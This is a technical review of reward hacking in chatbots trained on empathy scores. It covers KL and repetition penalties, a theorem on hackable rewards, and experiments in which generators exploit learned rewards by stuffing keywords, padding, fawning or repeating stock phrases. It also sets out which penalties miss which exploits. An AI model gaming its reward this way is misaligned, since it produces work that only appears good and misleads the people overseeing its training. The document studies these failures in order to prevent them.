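Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all texts add up to 1. It cancels when we divide one text's probability by another's, which leaves the ratio of their starting probabilities multiplied by exp(reward gap / β).

Suppose the stuffed reply with three "sorry"s starts out 10,000 times less likely than the plain one, and its reward is 1.4 higher, as it is without a repetition penalty. At a β of 0.1, the multiplier is exp(14), about 1.2 million, so the stuffed reply ends up 120 times likelier than the plain one. At a β of 0.2, the multiplier is exp(7), about 1,100, and the stuffed reply remains nine times less likely. The two are equally likely at a β of about 0.15, so a modest change in β can determine which of them the generator usually produces.

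A generator that usually writes plain text can still write many stuffed replies. The same arithmetic applies to groups of texts, provided that every text within a group has the same reward. If the starting model wrote one stuffed reply for every 10,000 plain ones, the optimal generator at a β of 0.2 would write stuffed replies about 10 percent of the time. A therapy chatbot that did this would be unusable, even though the KL penalty kept most of its replies plain.

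In this example, a repetition penalty of 1 changes the reward gap from +1.4 to −0.6. Combined with a KL penalty at β = 0.2, it reduces stuffed replies to about one in 200,000. The repetition penalty makes stuffed text less rewarding than plain text, whereas the KL penalty only limits how far the generator moves from the starting model for a given reward. A strong enough KL penalty would suppress repetition by itself, but it would also hold back improvements in empathy that require text the starting model seldom writes.

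### How repetition spreads during training

The formula describes an ideal end point. Whether a training run gets there depends on what the generator happens to write along the way, since it receives scores only for texts that it has produced. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how the average of a trait changes between generations. For a trait that one can read off a text, such as repetition:

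change in the trait's average level = covariance between the trait and the update factor

The update factor is the number by which one training step multiplies a text's probability. Suppose 2 percent of a generator's replies are repetitive, and a training step multiplies the probability of those replies by 1.2 on average. Their share rises to 2.4 percent, and this increase of 0.4 percentage points equals the covariance between the update factor and whether a reply is repetitive.

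A trait that appears in none of the outputs has no covariance with the score, so training can't select for it. A reply with ten "sorry"s might never turn up in the first few thousand samples. But replies with two probably would, and once training had made those more common, replies with three would appear more often. The generator could reach text it almost never wrote at the start through many small increases in repetition.

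Soubki and colleagues mainly study traits that spread even though the reward doesn't target them. In a toy experiment with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they gave some answers a label that didn't affect the reward. The label became more common when it tended to accompany good answers and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in the model's tendency to adopt wrong suggestions.

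Repetition could spread in the same indirect way. Longer replies may score higher for empathy, as they did in the English dataset, and they also contain more repeated words. Repetition would then increase with length even if the repeats themselves didn't raise the score. The Mandarin case doesn't show whether the repeats raised the score or only increased with length. A developer could find out by deleting the repeated words from finished replies and scoring them again. If the empathy logit fell, the repeats had been raising the score.

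Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. For a reward with several parts, the Price equation already suggests one way of separating the pressures. If a small training step raises each text's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, then the change in repetition is proportional to the covariance between repetition and the reward. This covariance splits into one term for each part of the reward:

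change in repetition ∝ (empathy weight × covariance with empathy logit) + (semantic weight × covariance with semantic logit) + (fluency weight × covariance with 1/perplexity) − (fluency weight × covariance with repetition penalty)

This is the break-even condition applied to a whole batch of replies instead of one added word. A team could calculate all four terms from the scores it logs during training and see whether the empathy classifier or the semantic classifier was causing the repetition. This would not require a second training run without the penalty. The result would be approximate, because all texts share the generator's parameters and real updates therefore also affect texts outside the batch.

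### What a word-level penalty misses

A penalty on repeated words misses a reply stuffed with different emotional words, such as this invented one: "So sorry. Heartbroken for you. Such grief, sadness, pain. Deepest sympathy, compassion, comfort." If the classifier favours all these words, the reply could score as well as one that says "sorry" eight times, and the penalty would be zero. Reducing words to their dictionary forms, as Alazraki and colleagues did, makes "feeling" and "feelings" count as a repeat, but not "sad" and "sadness". In Mandarin, *nánguò* and *nánshòu* can both describe feeling upset and share a character, but they count as different words.

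The generator could also put one strong word into each sentence of an otherwise ordinary reply. Such a reply might have low perplexity, no repeated words and a high empathy score without responding to anything the user wrote. It would be harder for a human reviewer to notice than a list of keywords.

The exemption for stop words creates another gap. Many English stop-word lists include every word of "I am here for you", so a generator could write the sentence five times without any penalty. Law and colleagues don't publish the list they used for Mandarin. A penalty on repeated phrases of three or four words would catch this kind of repetition, but not a string of synonyms.

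Neither kind of penalty applies to stock phrases that recur across replies, because the reward is computed for each reply separately. A KL penalty doesn't do much about them either, since common phrases are already likely under the starting model. If 10 percent of the starting model's replies open with "I'm so sorry to hear that", and this opening adds 0.5 to the reward, the formula for the optimal generator gives a share of 58 percent at a β of 0.2 and 94 percent at 0.1. Each of these replies could be natural on its own, but a user who talks to the chatbot every day would still find the opening repetitive.

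The penalty also lowers the scores of good replies. A counsellor may repeat words on purpose, as in "It wasn't your fault. It was never your fault." Other repetition is necessary. A considerate reply about a father in hospital might use "father" three times and "hospital" twice. At a penalty of 1, those three repeats would lose it 3 points, more than twice what the stuffed reply in the worked example gained from its extra "sorry"s. The generator could avoid the loss by switching between "father", "dad" and "parent", or by writing less. Since the Mandarin penalty accumulated with every repeated word, longer replies would generally have lost more points. That may not have mattered much for a chatbot with short lines, but it would in a system that writes several paragraphs.

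Some repetition is part of Mandarin grammar. Speakers soften a suggestion by doubling the verb, as in *shì yi shì*, "give it a try", and a program that splits this into separate words could count the second verb as a repeat. The form is useful in a therapy chatbot that recommends exercises.

### Whether any penalty could make the score safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem about policies that limits how far developers can hope to close the gaps by adding further penalties for synonyms, phrases, length and whatever else appears. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a text generator, this means the probability of each next token given the text so far. A policy's value is the average total reward it earns.

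Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies such that one function gives the first policy a strictly higher value and the other function gives the second a strictly higher value. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable. One function would normally be the true reward, here real empathy, and the other the proxy that developers can compute. Two further terms exclude uninteresting cases. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and two functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies identically.

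The theorem states that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set of policies are equivalent on it. Roughly, a set of policies is open if any small enough change to the probabilities in one of its policies gives another policy in the set. The proof assumes that the numbers of situations and actions are finite, that there are at least two actions, that every situation is reachable, and that the reward depends only on the current situation and action. A generator with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum reply length can satisfy these conditions, because the situation includes everything written so far.

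The set of all policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best. The result therefore still applies when we consider only generators that already score well.

A reward with a repetition penalty can rank individual replies correctly and still favor the worse of two generators, because a generator's value is an average over its replies. Suppose a user's father is in hospital, and three possible replies have true empathy values of 3 for a warm reply, 1 for a bland one and 0 for one stuffed with repeated keywords. After the penalty, their rewards are 3, 1 and 0.9, which is the right order. A generator that writes the warm reply 20 percent of the time and the stuffed one 80 percent of the time has an average reward of 1.32 and an average true value of 0.6. A generator that always writes the bland reply averages 1 on both. Training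 could therefore raise the reward by moving from the bland generator to the mixed one, even though the mixed one has a lower true value.

A larger penalty doesn't necessarily solve this. If the stuffed reply's reward were −5, a generator that wrote it 40 percent of the time and the warm reply otherwise would have a reward of −0.2 and a true value of 1.8, so the reward would now rank it too low. With the other two rewards at 3 and 1, only a reward of exactly 0 for the stuffed reply avoids every reversal. The theorem means that no set of penalties makes an empathy score unhackable unless the corrected score ranks every possible generator exactly as real empathy would, and a count of repeated words can't be expected to achieve that.

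The result is less discouraging in practice than it may sound. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Under the definition, a reversal counts however small it is, and even if training would never encounter it. Reversals in both directions count, although undervaluing a good generator is much less worrying than overvaluing a bad one. A penalty can make the harmful reversals smaller and harder to reach, which may be enough for a developer's purposes.

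The theorem also may not apply literally to neural generators. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible beginnings of a reply, so it can't vary every probability independently, and its possible policies probably don't contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues only partly characterise such sets. They show by example that some infinite sets without an open subset allow a useful unhackable proxy and others don't.

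A second theorem states that for a finite set of policies, there is always a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in the theorem's conditions. The original required only that two policies in the set differ in how often they take each action in each situation. The corrected version requires that the policies don't all lie on one line when each is plotted as a point using these frequencies.

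Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth one point. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it for only one is not, because cleaning that room alone would then score higher than cleaning both of the others. Choosing from a list of approved replies, as the English chatbot did, is closer to the finite case than open-ended generation is. But the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and an empathy classifier with a repetition penalty may not be one.

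*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) gives a later definition that developers can test more easily. It starts from a base policy on which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and defines reward hacking as occurring when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the base policy. Developers could use the warm-started generator as the base and have human raters compare its replies with those of the trained generator. However, the definition uses an average, which can hide a serious fault. Suppose the base generator's replies have a true value of 1, and training raises 90 percent of them to 1.5 but turns the rest into keyword strings worth 0. The average rises to 1.35, so this does not count as reward hacking, although one user in ten receives a string of keywords.

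## Controlled experiments on repetition and repetition penalties

The ideal test of whether training teaches a generator to repeat keywords more often would train one generator twice on the same empathy classifier, with and without a repetition penalty, and count the repeats in both versions. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest experiments either use learned rewards for puzzles, translation or counselling, or test repetition penalties with rewards that have little to do with empathy.

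### How training amplifies small flaws in a reward

Pang and colleagues began with Sudoku because a program can check every answer. They wrote each grid as a row of 81 numbers, gave a small generator at least the first 36, and trained it to fill in the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the finished grid was valid.

The classifier learned from a million grids, half of them labelled valid. The researchers deliberately included 500 invalid grids (0.05 percent of the total) among those labelled valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the set did. This imitates annotators who all make the same mistake about one unusual kind of text. The classifier was 99.3 percent accurate on held-back grids, but that test could hardly have exposed the flaw. Only about 25 of the 50,000 held-back grids would have ended in 7, and the test counted agreement with their wrong labels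 as correct. When the researchers tried 1,000 other invalid grids ending in 7, the classifier rated all of them valid.

A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid got 74.7 percent of its answers right. Under reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8 and about 85 percent of answers ended in 7, but fewer than 15 percent were valid at any point in training. The empathy ratings behind the Mandarin chatbot surely contain more than 0.05 percent errors, but scattered errors would probably do less damage than the planted ones, which mattered because they shared a feature that the generator could easily produce.

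In another version of the experiment, all the labels were correct, but every grid used to train the classifier ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, and 659 in 1,000 that ended in something else. The reward again rose above 0.8, while fewer than 10 percent of answers were valid. This version is closer to keyword repetition, because the annotators may have rated every text sensibly but never seen a string of condolences.

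A third version is relevant to repetition penalties because almost every invalid grid had a repeated number among its last nine, and valid grids never did. The classifier was 99.9 percent accurate on held-back grids, apparently by checking for little besides repeats. Early in training, about 91 percent of the generator's answers avoided repeats. Those answers earned an average reward of about 0.98, but 92.8 percent of them were wrong. An empathy reward that relied heavily on punishing repetition could likewise lead a generator to write varied text that isn't empathetic.

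The researchers designed these flaws themselves, and the generator had only 43,000 parameters. The Sudoku results show that a very accurate classifier can be a terrible reward, but not how often ordinary sets of ratings contain a flaw this easy to exploit.

### Stock words and repetition in translation

The translation experiments used real annotations and planted nothing. In one, the reward came from a model that predicted whether experts would have marked each token of a Chinese-to-English translation as an error. The experts had left 98.3 percent of ellipses ("...") unmarked. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. The generator's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never exceeded 21.0 afterwards.

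In another run the generator favoured the word "conduct", which made up only 0.01 percent of the annotated tokens and was unmarked in about 95 percent of its uses. In one output, 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus. In a further run, "in accordance with" became common. Pang and colleagues suspect that suppressing particular words would only make the generator switch to others, which might be harder to spot.

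"Sorry" could plausibly have the same role in an empathy dataset that "conduct" had in the translation data. However, the translation reward scored each token separately, so a safe word added to the reward wherever it appeared, while an empathy classifier gives one score to the whole reply. The stock words also mostly recurred across translations rather than within one, so a penalty on repeats within a text would have missed much of the repetition.

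Repetition within a text increased in the experiment with BLEURT, a learned metric that estimates how people would rate a translation. Pang and colleagues measured the share of three-word sequences (3-grams) that had already occurred in the same text. For example, "I am so sorry, I am so sorry" has six 3-grams, two of them repeats, so its repetition rate is 33 percent. Their worked example divides by fewer 3-grams than the text contains, so their percentages may be slightly too high. Of the 247,157 rated translations used to train BLEURT, only 58 had a repetition rate above 40 percent.

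Training a German-to-English generator on this metric raised its score on the test set from 63.9 to 65.5. For long passages, those with more than 180 source tokens, human translations had a repetition rate of 12 percent. The generator's rate was well above that and climbed as the scores rose. One output with a rate of just under 40 percent kept repeating "and then, you know". Large KL penalties did not solve the problem.

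Translations with a repetition rate above 40 percent had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, and those below 20 percent averaged 42.3. This is a weaker effect than the Mandarin team reported for its classifiers, and such a small difference doesn't explain why repetition increased. Repetition may have raised the scores of particular passages without showing up in averages over different ones, or it may have accompanied something else that scored well. Still, the result shows that a reward learned from human ratings can fail to curb even gross repetition. I expect an empathy classifier to do no better, since BLEURT at least compares each output with a human translation, and the classifier has no reference answer.

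The same kind of gap in the ratings can also make outputs too short. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser using a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to its articles. Every rated summary had at least seven tokens, but more than 90 percent of the trained summariser's outputs had only one or two. Whether a generator trained on an empathy score writes too much or too little probably depends on whether the score rises or falls with length. Longer replies had higher ratings in the English chatbot's dataset, which favours padding.

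### Repetition penalties in early dialogue training

Developers were penalising repetition in chatbots well before the Self-Attachment systems. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, because chatbots trained only by imitation tended to get stuck, for instance with both sides saying "See you later" indefinitely. Their reward was:

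reward = 0.25 × ease of answering + 0.25 × information flow + 0.5 × coherence

The information-flow part of the reward discourages repetition. A network converts each turn into a vector, and the reward is the negative log of the cosine similarity between consecutive turns by the same speaker. Identical turns have a similarity of 1 and receive a reward of 0. A similarity of 0.9 gives 0.11, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.69.

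The new model's conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average before they became dull or repetitive, compared with 3.40 for the old model that training started from. Human judges preferred the new model's conversations in 72 percent of comparisons and the old model's in 12 percent. For single replies, they preferred the new model in 40 percent of comparisons and the old model in 36 percent. Li and colleagues did not train a version without the information-flow part, so it is unknown how much that part contributed to the improvement.

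The repetition penalty compares each turn only with the same speaker's previous one, so it misses longer loops. In one simulated dialogue, the speakers ask each other's age, then name, then age again, without being penalized. An empathetic chatbot could avoid the penalty in the same way by alternating between two stock condolences.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) combined a repetition penalty with a reward for positive sentiment, probably the early reward most similar to an empathy reward. They rescaled five scores to have the same spread and added them with these weights: 0.5 for repetition, 0.25 for asking questions, 0.15 for sentiment, and 0.05 each for toxicity and for similarity to the user's message.

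The repetition score was negative when the chatbot reused words from its own earlier turns, not counting stop words and question words. The toxicity score was also negative. Repetition had more than three times the weight of sentiment.

The team also trained chatbots on each score alone, and crowd workers talked to them and rated them from 1 to 7. The ratings below are for chatbots trained with REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts the probability of each word. The total also includes ratings for fluency and how well replies fitted what the user had written.

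| Only reward | Quality | Diversity | Total of four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| question | 2.39 | 2.45 | 9.80 |
| repetition penalty | 2.74 | 4.28 | 11.92 |
| sentiment | 2.80 | 3.90 | 12.43 |

The question score was positive whenever a reply contained a question word and a question mark, and the chatbot soon learned to repeat one question. This version had the lowest total of the ten in the study, but people talked to it the longest, so a developer who judged by conversation length would have ranked it best.

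Saleh and colleagues report no collapse of this kind from training on sentiment alone, and the diversity rating was respectable. Training on a learned emotional score evidently doesn't always produce keyword repetition, at least in a run of that length. This is the best counterexample I know of, though ordinary sentences may satisfy a score for cheerfulness more easily than a score for empathy.

Training on the question score also gave very different results with the team's own method, which adjusts a representation of the whole reply as well as individual words. That chatbot scored lower on the question reward but had the highest total, 14.14. A training method that is slower to exploit a faulty reward may therefore still produce a usable chatbot.

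Saleh and colleagues argue that a combination of partly conflicting scores is harder to exploit than any single score. The Mandarin case is a reason not to rely on this, because the generator there exploited the empathy and semantic rewards together. The five-part reward was not tested without the repetition penalty either.

### Penalties against padded reasoning

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares training with and without a repetition penalty on mathematics problems. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote out its reasoning before each answer. The reward encouraged longer attempts at problems the model couldn't solve. For a correct attempt, the reward fell from 2 to 1 as the attempt grew longer. For a wrong attempt, it was −10 if the attempt was very short, −5 at half the maximum length, and close to 0 just below the maximum of 14,336 tokens.

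With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a sign that it was trying fewer new approaches. Both this run and the comparison run used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01.

The repetition penalty gave −0.05 to each token in any 40-token sequence that had already occurred in the same text. Repeating a 40-token passage lowered the reward by up to 2, whereas the extra length added about 0.03 on average. The 0.01 per word in the English Self-Attachment score would have given a far smaller margin. The run with the penalty produced shorter reasoning and did better on the test problems. The researchers add that when the model was getting few problems right, repetition increased and they needed a stronger penalty, which fits the break-even condition.

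They also tested how to spread the penalty for a repeat over the tokens before it, using a setting called the discount factor. At a factor of 1, every earlier token receives the same penalty, and lower values concentrate it on the nearest tokens. A token 100 places before the repeat receives 90 percent of the penalty at 0.999 and 37 percent at 0.99. Accuracy on one set of mathematics problems was 55.7 percent at a factor of 1, 58.0 at 0.999 and 57.8 at 0.99, and 0.999 was also the best on two of the other three benchmarks. The differences are modest but consistent with a later result on AI agents.

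*DeLoop* (2026) studies agents that repeat the same action during long tasks. Before training, an agent built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got stuck in loops in 57.3 percent of tasks. Training with a single reward at the end of each task, based on whether the agent had looped, reduced this only to 47.3 percent, while penalising each looping action reduced it to 15.0 percent. A single score for a whole reply is just as imprecise as the end-of-task reward, but that should matter less in 30 words than in thousands of tokens of reasoning.

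*Gazal-R1* (2025) reports the same exploit in a medical model, which repeated phrases to satisfy a reward for length until its developers penalised repeated 3-grams. In both this case and the mathematics one, the reward for length was a formula that any padding could satisfy, including repetition. An empathy classifier is less predictable, so the size of penalty that works against it has to be measured.

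### What different penalties would catch in a short reply

Current systems use several formulas. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), on a model that detects forged images and text, has one of the simplest:

penalty = −1 × (1 − number of different 3-grams / total number of 3-grams)

The table applies this to some invented replies, next to the Mandarin system's rule of counting repeated words other than stop words.

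| Reply | Repeated words | 3-gram penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, pain, sorry, father, sorry, hospital." | 2 | 0 |
| "I am so sorry, I am so sorry." | 1 | −0.33 |
| "I am here for you. I am here for you." | 0 | −0.38 |
| "Heartbroken, grieving, aching, tearful, sorry." | 0 | 0 |

The 3-gram rule catches the repeated sentence made of stop words but misses the scattered keywords that the Mandarin team described. A 40-token rule would flag none of these replies, because they are too short to contain a repeat that long.

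*ReasonXL* (2026), on reasoning in several European languages, combines penalties for repeated sequences of one to five tokens, for runs of a single character, and for any token that makes up more than 15 percent of the text. The last penalty would apply to "sorry" in the first reply. Taken literally, it would also penalize every word in a six-word sentence, since each is 17 percent of the text, so a chatbot that writes short replies would need a different threshold. The combined penalty can't exceed 1 and has a weight of 0.3, so an empathy logit, which has no upper limit, could outweigh it.

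*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a problem with synonyms in a model trained to name the emotions that people express. The reward compared the model's list of emotion words with a list of correct ones and disregarded synonyms. The model began producing long lists because extra synonyms did not lower the reward and each further word was another chance of a match. The developers then multiplied the reward by a factor that depends on how many emotion words the model listed and how many were correct.

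This is keyword stuffing with emotional vocabulary, in a task that consists of listing such words. An empathy reward could similarly limit the number of emotional words in a reply, whether or not they repeat. Multiplying the score by a penalty factor below one has an advantage over subtracting a fixed amount, because the penalty grows with the score. However, this would require a score that is never negative. Halving a logit of −2 raises it to −1, so the penalty would reward replies it was meant to punish.

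*Typhoon OCR 2* (Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues, 2026) found that supervised training, not a reward, made a document transcription model more likely to get stuck repeating text. Reinforcement learning with repetition penalties then cut the share of looping pages from 3.2 to 0.7 percent, or from about ten pages to two in a set of 320. The reward was zero for any output that ran into the length limit, and smaller for heavy repetition. It also compared each output with a correct transcript, which doesn't exist for an empathetic reply. That comparison would discourage loops anyway, so the reduction can't be attributed to the penalties alone.

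### Counselling rewards on current models

The most relevant recent experiment is by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained Qwen3.5, a far more capable model than the GPT-2 behind the Mandarin chatbot, to write a counsellor's next reply. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. To check whether the counselling was actually good, they used MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient and another grades the counsellor from 1 to 6.

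With the reward model alone, the reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, while the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60 percent. In a parallel experiment on story writing, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The remedy was a set of penalties that grew during training. Every five steps, a large language model looked through a sample of replies for faults that the reward seemed to encourage and described at most one new fault. A second model then checked every reply against the list:

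reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed faults in the reply

With these penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. "Okay" openings spread as before and declined only after a penalty specifically targeted them. The largest improvement was in the grade for natural, unformulaic replies, which was 3.66 late in training, compared with 2.52 without penalties. The model that proposed the penalties also did the grading, but two other graders agreed on the result.

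The list for counselling eventually had 20 faults, and none of them was repeating emotional words within a reply. The nearest was spending three or more sentences restating what the user had said, which resembles the topical keywords in the Mandarin case. A strong generator trained on a learned counselling reward seems to settle on openings and patterns that are acceptable once but tiresome in every reply, rather than writing "sorry, so sorry, pain, sorry". A count of repeated words would miss nearly all of these patterns.

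Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of replies to its training data, in which the better reply had none of the listed faults, and used the repaired model to train a new counsellor. The counsellor's MindEval score rose and then fell as before, and its faults were mostly new ones.

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, come closest to the ideal test, because they trained the same models on a counselling reward with and without a term against repetition. What they counted were supportive moves, such as validating a feeling, giving advice or asking a question. They distinguish ten of these. The novelty term compares the mix of moves in a reply with the mix in the previous one:

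novelty = sum over the ten moves of (share now) × log(share now / share before)

It is zero when the two mixes are the same, and the team capped it at 5. They also tried a term that rewarded a broad mix of moves within one reply. The results for their 4-billion-parameter model are below, with an LLM judge rating empathy from 1 to 5.

| Training | Empathy | Moves per reply | Chance that a move recurs in the next reply |
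|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.75 | 4.65 | 57% |
| counselling reward | 4.62 | 6.58 | 67% |
| counselling reward + novelty | 4.67 | 4.67 | 42% |
| counselling reward + breadth | 3.49 | 8.83 | 86% |

The counselling reward by itself increased recurrence, but much of the increase may be due to longer replies. Replies grew from 75 to 205 words, and if each of ten moves appeared in 66 percent of replies at random, it would recur 66 percent of the time. The novelty term's effect is less easily explained by length, because the term returned the number of moves to its original level and made them recur less often than in the untrained model, without lowering rated empathy. In a smaller model, the term only returned recurrence to its original level.

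The breadth term, which rewarded variety within a reply, backfired because it was also exploitable. The model packed almost every kind of move into each reply and began to talk about itself. A developer who wants less repetition in an empathetic chatbot should probably compare each reply with earlier ones and avoid rewarding variety within a reply. However, Zhan and colleagues gave every model the same human conversations to continue, so it is unclear whether the benefit lasts once a model has to build on its own replies.

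Rewards from an LLM judge can also increase repetition, though perhaps less dramatically. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model was trained to write stories that a judge graded against written criteria, and its score on a measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58. A method that used pairwise comparisons and a planned order of criteria instead lowered the score to 7.52, a larger change than the increase.

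### Penalties outside the reward

Many developers deal with repetition only when the finished model generates text. A frequency penalty lowers a token's logit each time the token appears, and a presence penalty lowers it once. Both penalties add little computation and need no retraining, but the effects of training can outweigh them.

Suppose "sorry" and "together" are equally likely as the next word before a frequency penalty lowers the logit of "sorry" by 1 for its earlier uses. "Sorry" is then 0.37 times as likely as "together". If training on an empathy reward without the penalty had raised the logit of "sorry" by 3, "sorry" would be 7.4 times as likely as "together" even with the penalty on. A stronger penalty could offset this, but it would also suppress words that a reply needs to repeat, such as "father" and "hospital".

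Applying the penalty when sampling training replies makes repetitive replies less common, so training has fewer chances to reinforce them. Any that do appear still receive a higher reward, and if the updates act on the model's own logits, they can raise those logits enough to cancel the penalty. An outright ban on repeats would prevent this, but it would also block useful repeats.

Nonesung and colleagues point out that training samples have to contain the failures a reward is meant to penalise. If a sampling penalty keeps loops out of the samples, a repetition penalty in the reward has nothing to act on, and the loops may return when someone runs the model without the sampling penalty.

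Sampling penalties can also fail completely. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a language model that writes single bytes instead of words or pieces of words, so it has only 256 possible tokens. All the common bytes appear within a few steps, the penalties lower all their probabilities together, and the loops continue. Chinese text has thousands of characters, so a Mandarin chatbot wouldn't have this problem as severely.

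Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the model itself but needs no reward. It adds a second loss to ordinary supervised training. For each token that has already appeared and isn't the correct next one, the loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of repeating it. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.01, so training lowers the probability of repeats that the model was likely to produce. A team could use this for the warm start to make repetition rarer before reinforcement learning begins, but a later empathy reward could bring it back.

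*Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) reports that models trained with a repetition penalty learned to get around it by switching to rare words, which improved the repetition measure but left the text fragmented.

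## Empathy-trained systems compared: what designers add to the empathy score

Most teams that train a generator on an empathy score add something to stop it from exploiting the score. The Self-Attachment chatbots used a repetition penalty. Six other systems, published between 2021 and 2026, use different additions, none of which counts repeated words.

The two earlier systems are small. *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes PARTNER, a version of GPT-2 trained to edit the replies people write to each other on a peer-support platform. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes EmpRL, which is built on a model with 220 million parameters and writes the next reply in a conversation about an emotional event.

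The later systems start from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and use language models as judges. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rewards a chatbot for improving a simulated user's mood. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a companion chatbot separate rewards for empathy and for sounding human. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards both a reply and the reasoning that precedes it. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the verdicts of several language model judges.

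| System | Main guards on the empathy score | What the team removed or varied | Who judged the replies | Exploits the team reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNER | capped scale; rewards for fluency, coherence and relevance | coherence, relevance | the reward's own classifier; six clinical psychology students | none |
| EmpRL | target taken from a human reply; KL penalty | KL penalty, empathy reward | the reward's own classifiers; three students from the team | none |
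| RLVER | varied simulated users; written reasoning before each reply | reasoning, type of simulated user | the simulated user from training; another LLM judge | stock reassurance |
| Echo-N1 | trained LLM judge; reference reply; yes-or-no reward | all three | LLM judges, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro | extreme length; strange text that a judge took for human |
| PEER | reference reply; smaller reward for replies that resemble others | the resemblance rule | two LLM judges; three annotators | repetitive replies late in training |
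| PERM | harmonic mean of three scores; penalties for poor quality and length | each score, the quality penalty | LLM judges; 68 online participants | fawning replies |

### PARTNER and the three-mechanism scale

PARTNER scores a reply on three mechanisms of empathy. An emotional reaction expresses warmth or compassion, an interpretation shows an understanding of the other person's feelings or experiences, and an exploration is an attempt to find out more about them. A reply to the user whose father is in hospital could contain all three: "I'm so sorry. It must be frightening to wait for news. What has been going through your mind at night?" The reply gets 0, 1 or 2 points for each mechanism, so the total runs from 0 to 6. The classifier that assigns these points is about 80 percent accurate.

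If the classifier distinguishes the mechanisms, repeating "sorry" can earn at most 2 of the 6 points, and gaining more would require a different kind of text. The score also has a maximum, unlike the logit in the Mandarin system.

The generator edits a reply by inserting or replacing sentences, and it can choose to stop. Its reward is:

reward = 1 × gain in empathy + 10 × 1/perplexity + 0.1 × coherence + 0.1 × mutual information

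Coherence is another classifier's estimate of how likely the new sentence is to belong with the sentences around it. Mutual information combines how likely the reply is given the user's message with how likely the message is given the reply. It favours replies that suit this message and few others, although a reply that only repeats the message's keywords might also score well. Sharma and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 for each part and kept the best combination. They describe neither a repetition penalty nor a KL penalty.

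The weight of 10 makes perplexity deter jumbled keywords much more strongly than a weight of 1 would. PARTNER's rewritten replies have an average perplexity of about 7.4, which earns roughly 1.36 points. A string of keywords with a perplexity of 1,000 would earn 0.01, so it would need two extra empathy points to score higher overall. But the same weight can reward repeated sentences. If a repeat halved the perplexity to 3.7, the fluency reward would double, and the extra 1.36 points would be worth more than one empathy point.

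The team trained two versions without one of the smaller rewards and tested the model from before reinforcement learning. In the table below, distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and distinct-2 is the same ratio for pairs of words.

| Version | Gain in empathy | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm start only | 0.75 | 0.0816 | 0.4238 |
| full training | 1.64 | 0.0659 | 0.3807 |
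| no coherence reward | 1.61 | 0.0663 | 0.3844 |
| no mutual information | 1.61 | 0.0674 | 0.3859 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the gain in empathy, while distinct-1 fell by 19 percent and distinct-2 by 10 percent. Diversity was slightly higher without the mutual information reward, which was meant to protect it. The reward's weight of 0.1 may have been too small to have much effect.

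This loss of diversity may have causes other than keyword repetition. Distinct scores also fall when replies get longer, because common words recur, and the team does not compare reply lengths before and after reinforcement learning. The scores are also calculated over all the replies together, so they fall whether a phrase is repeated within one reply or appears once in each of a hundred. The team never removed the fluency reward, the closest counterpart to the part the Mandarin team modified.

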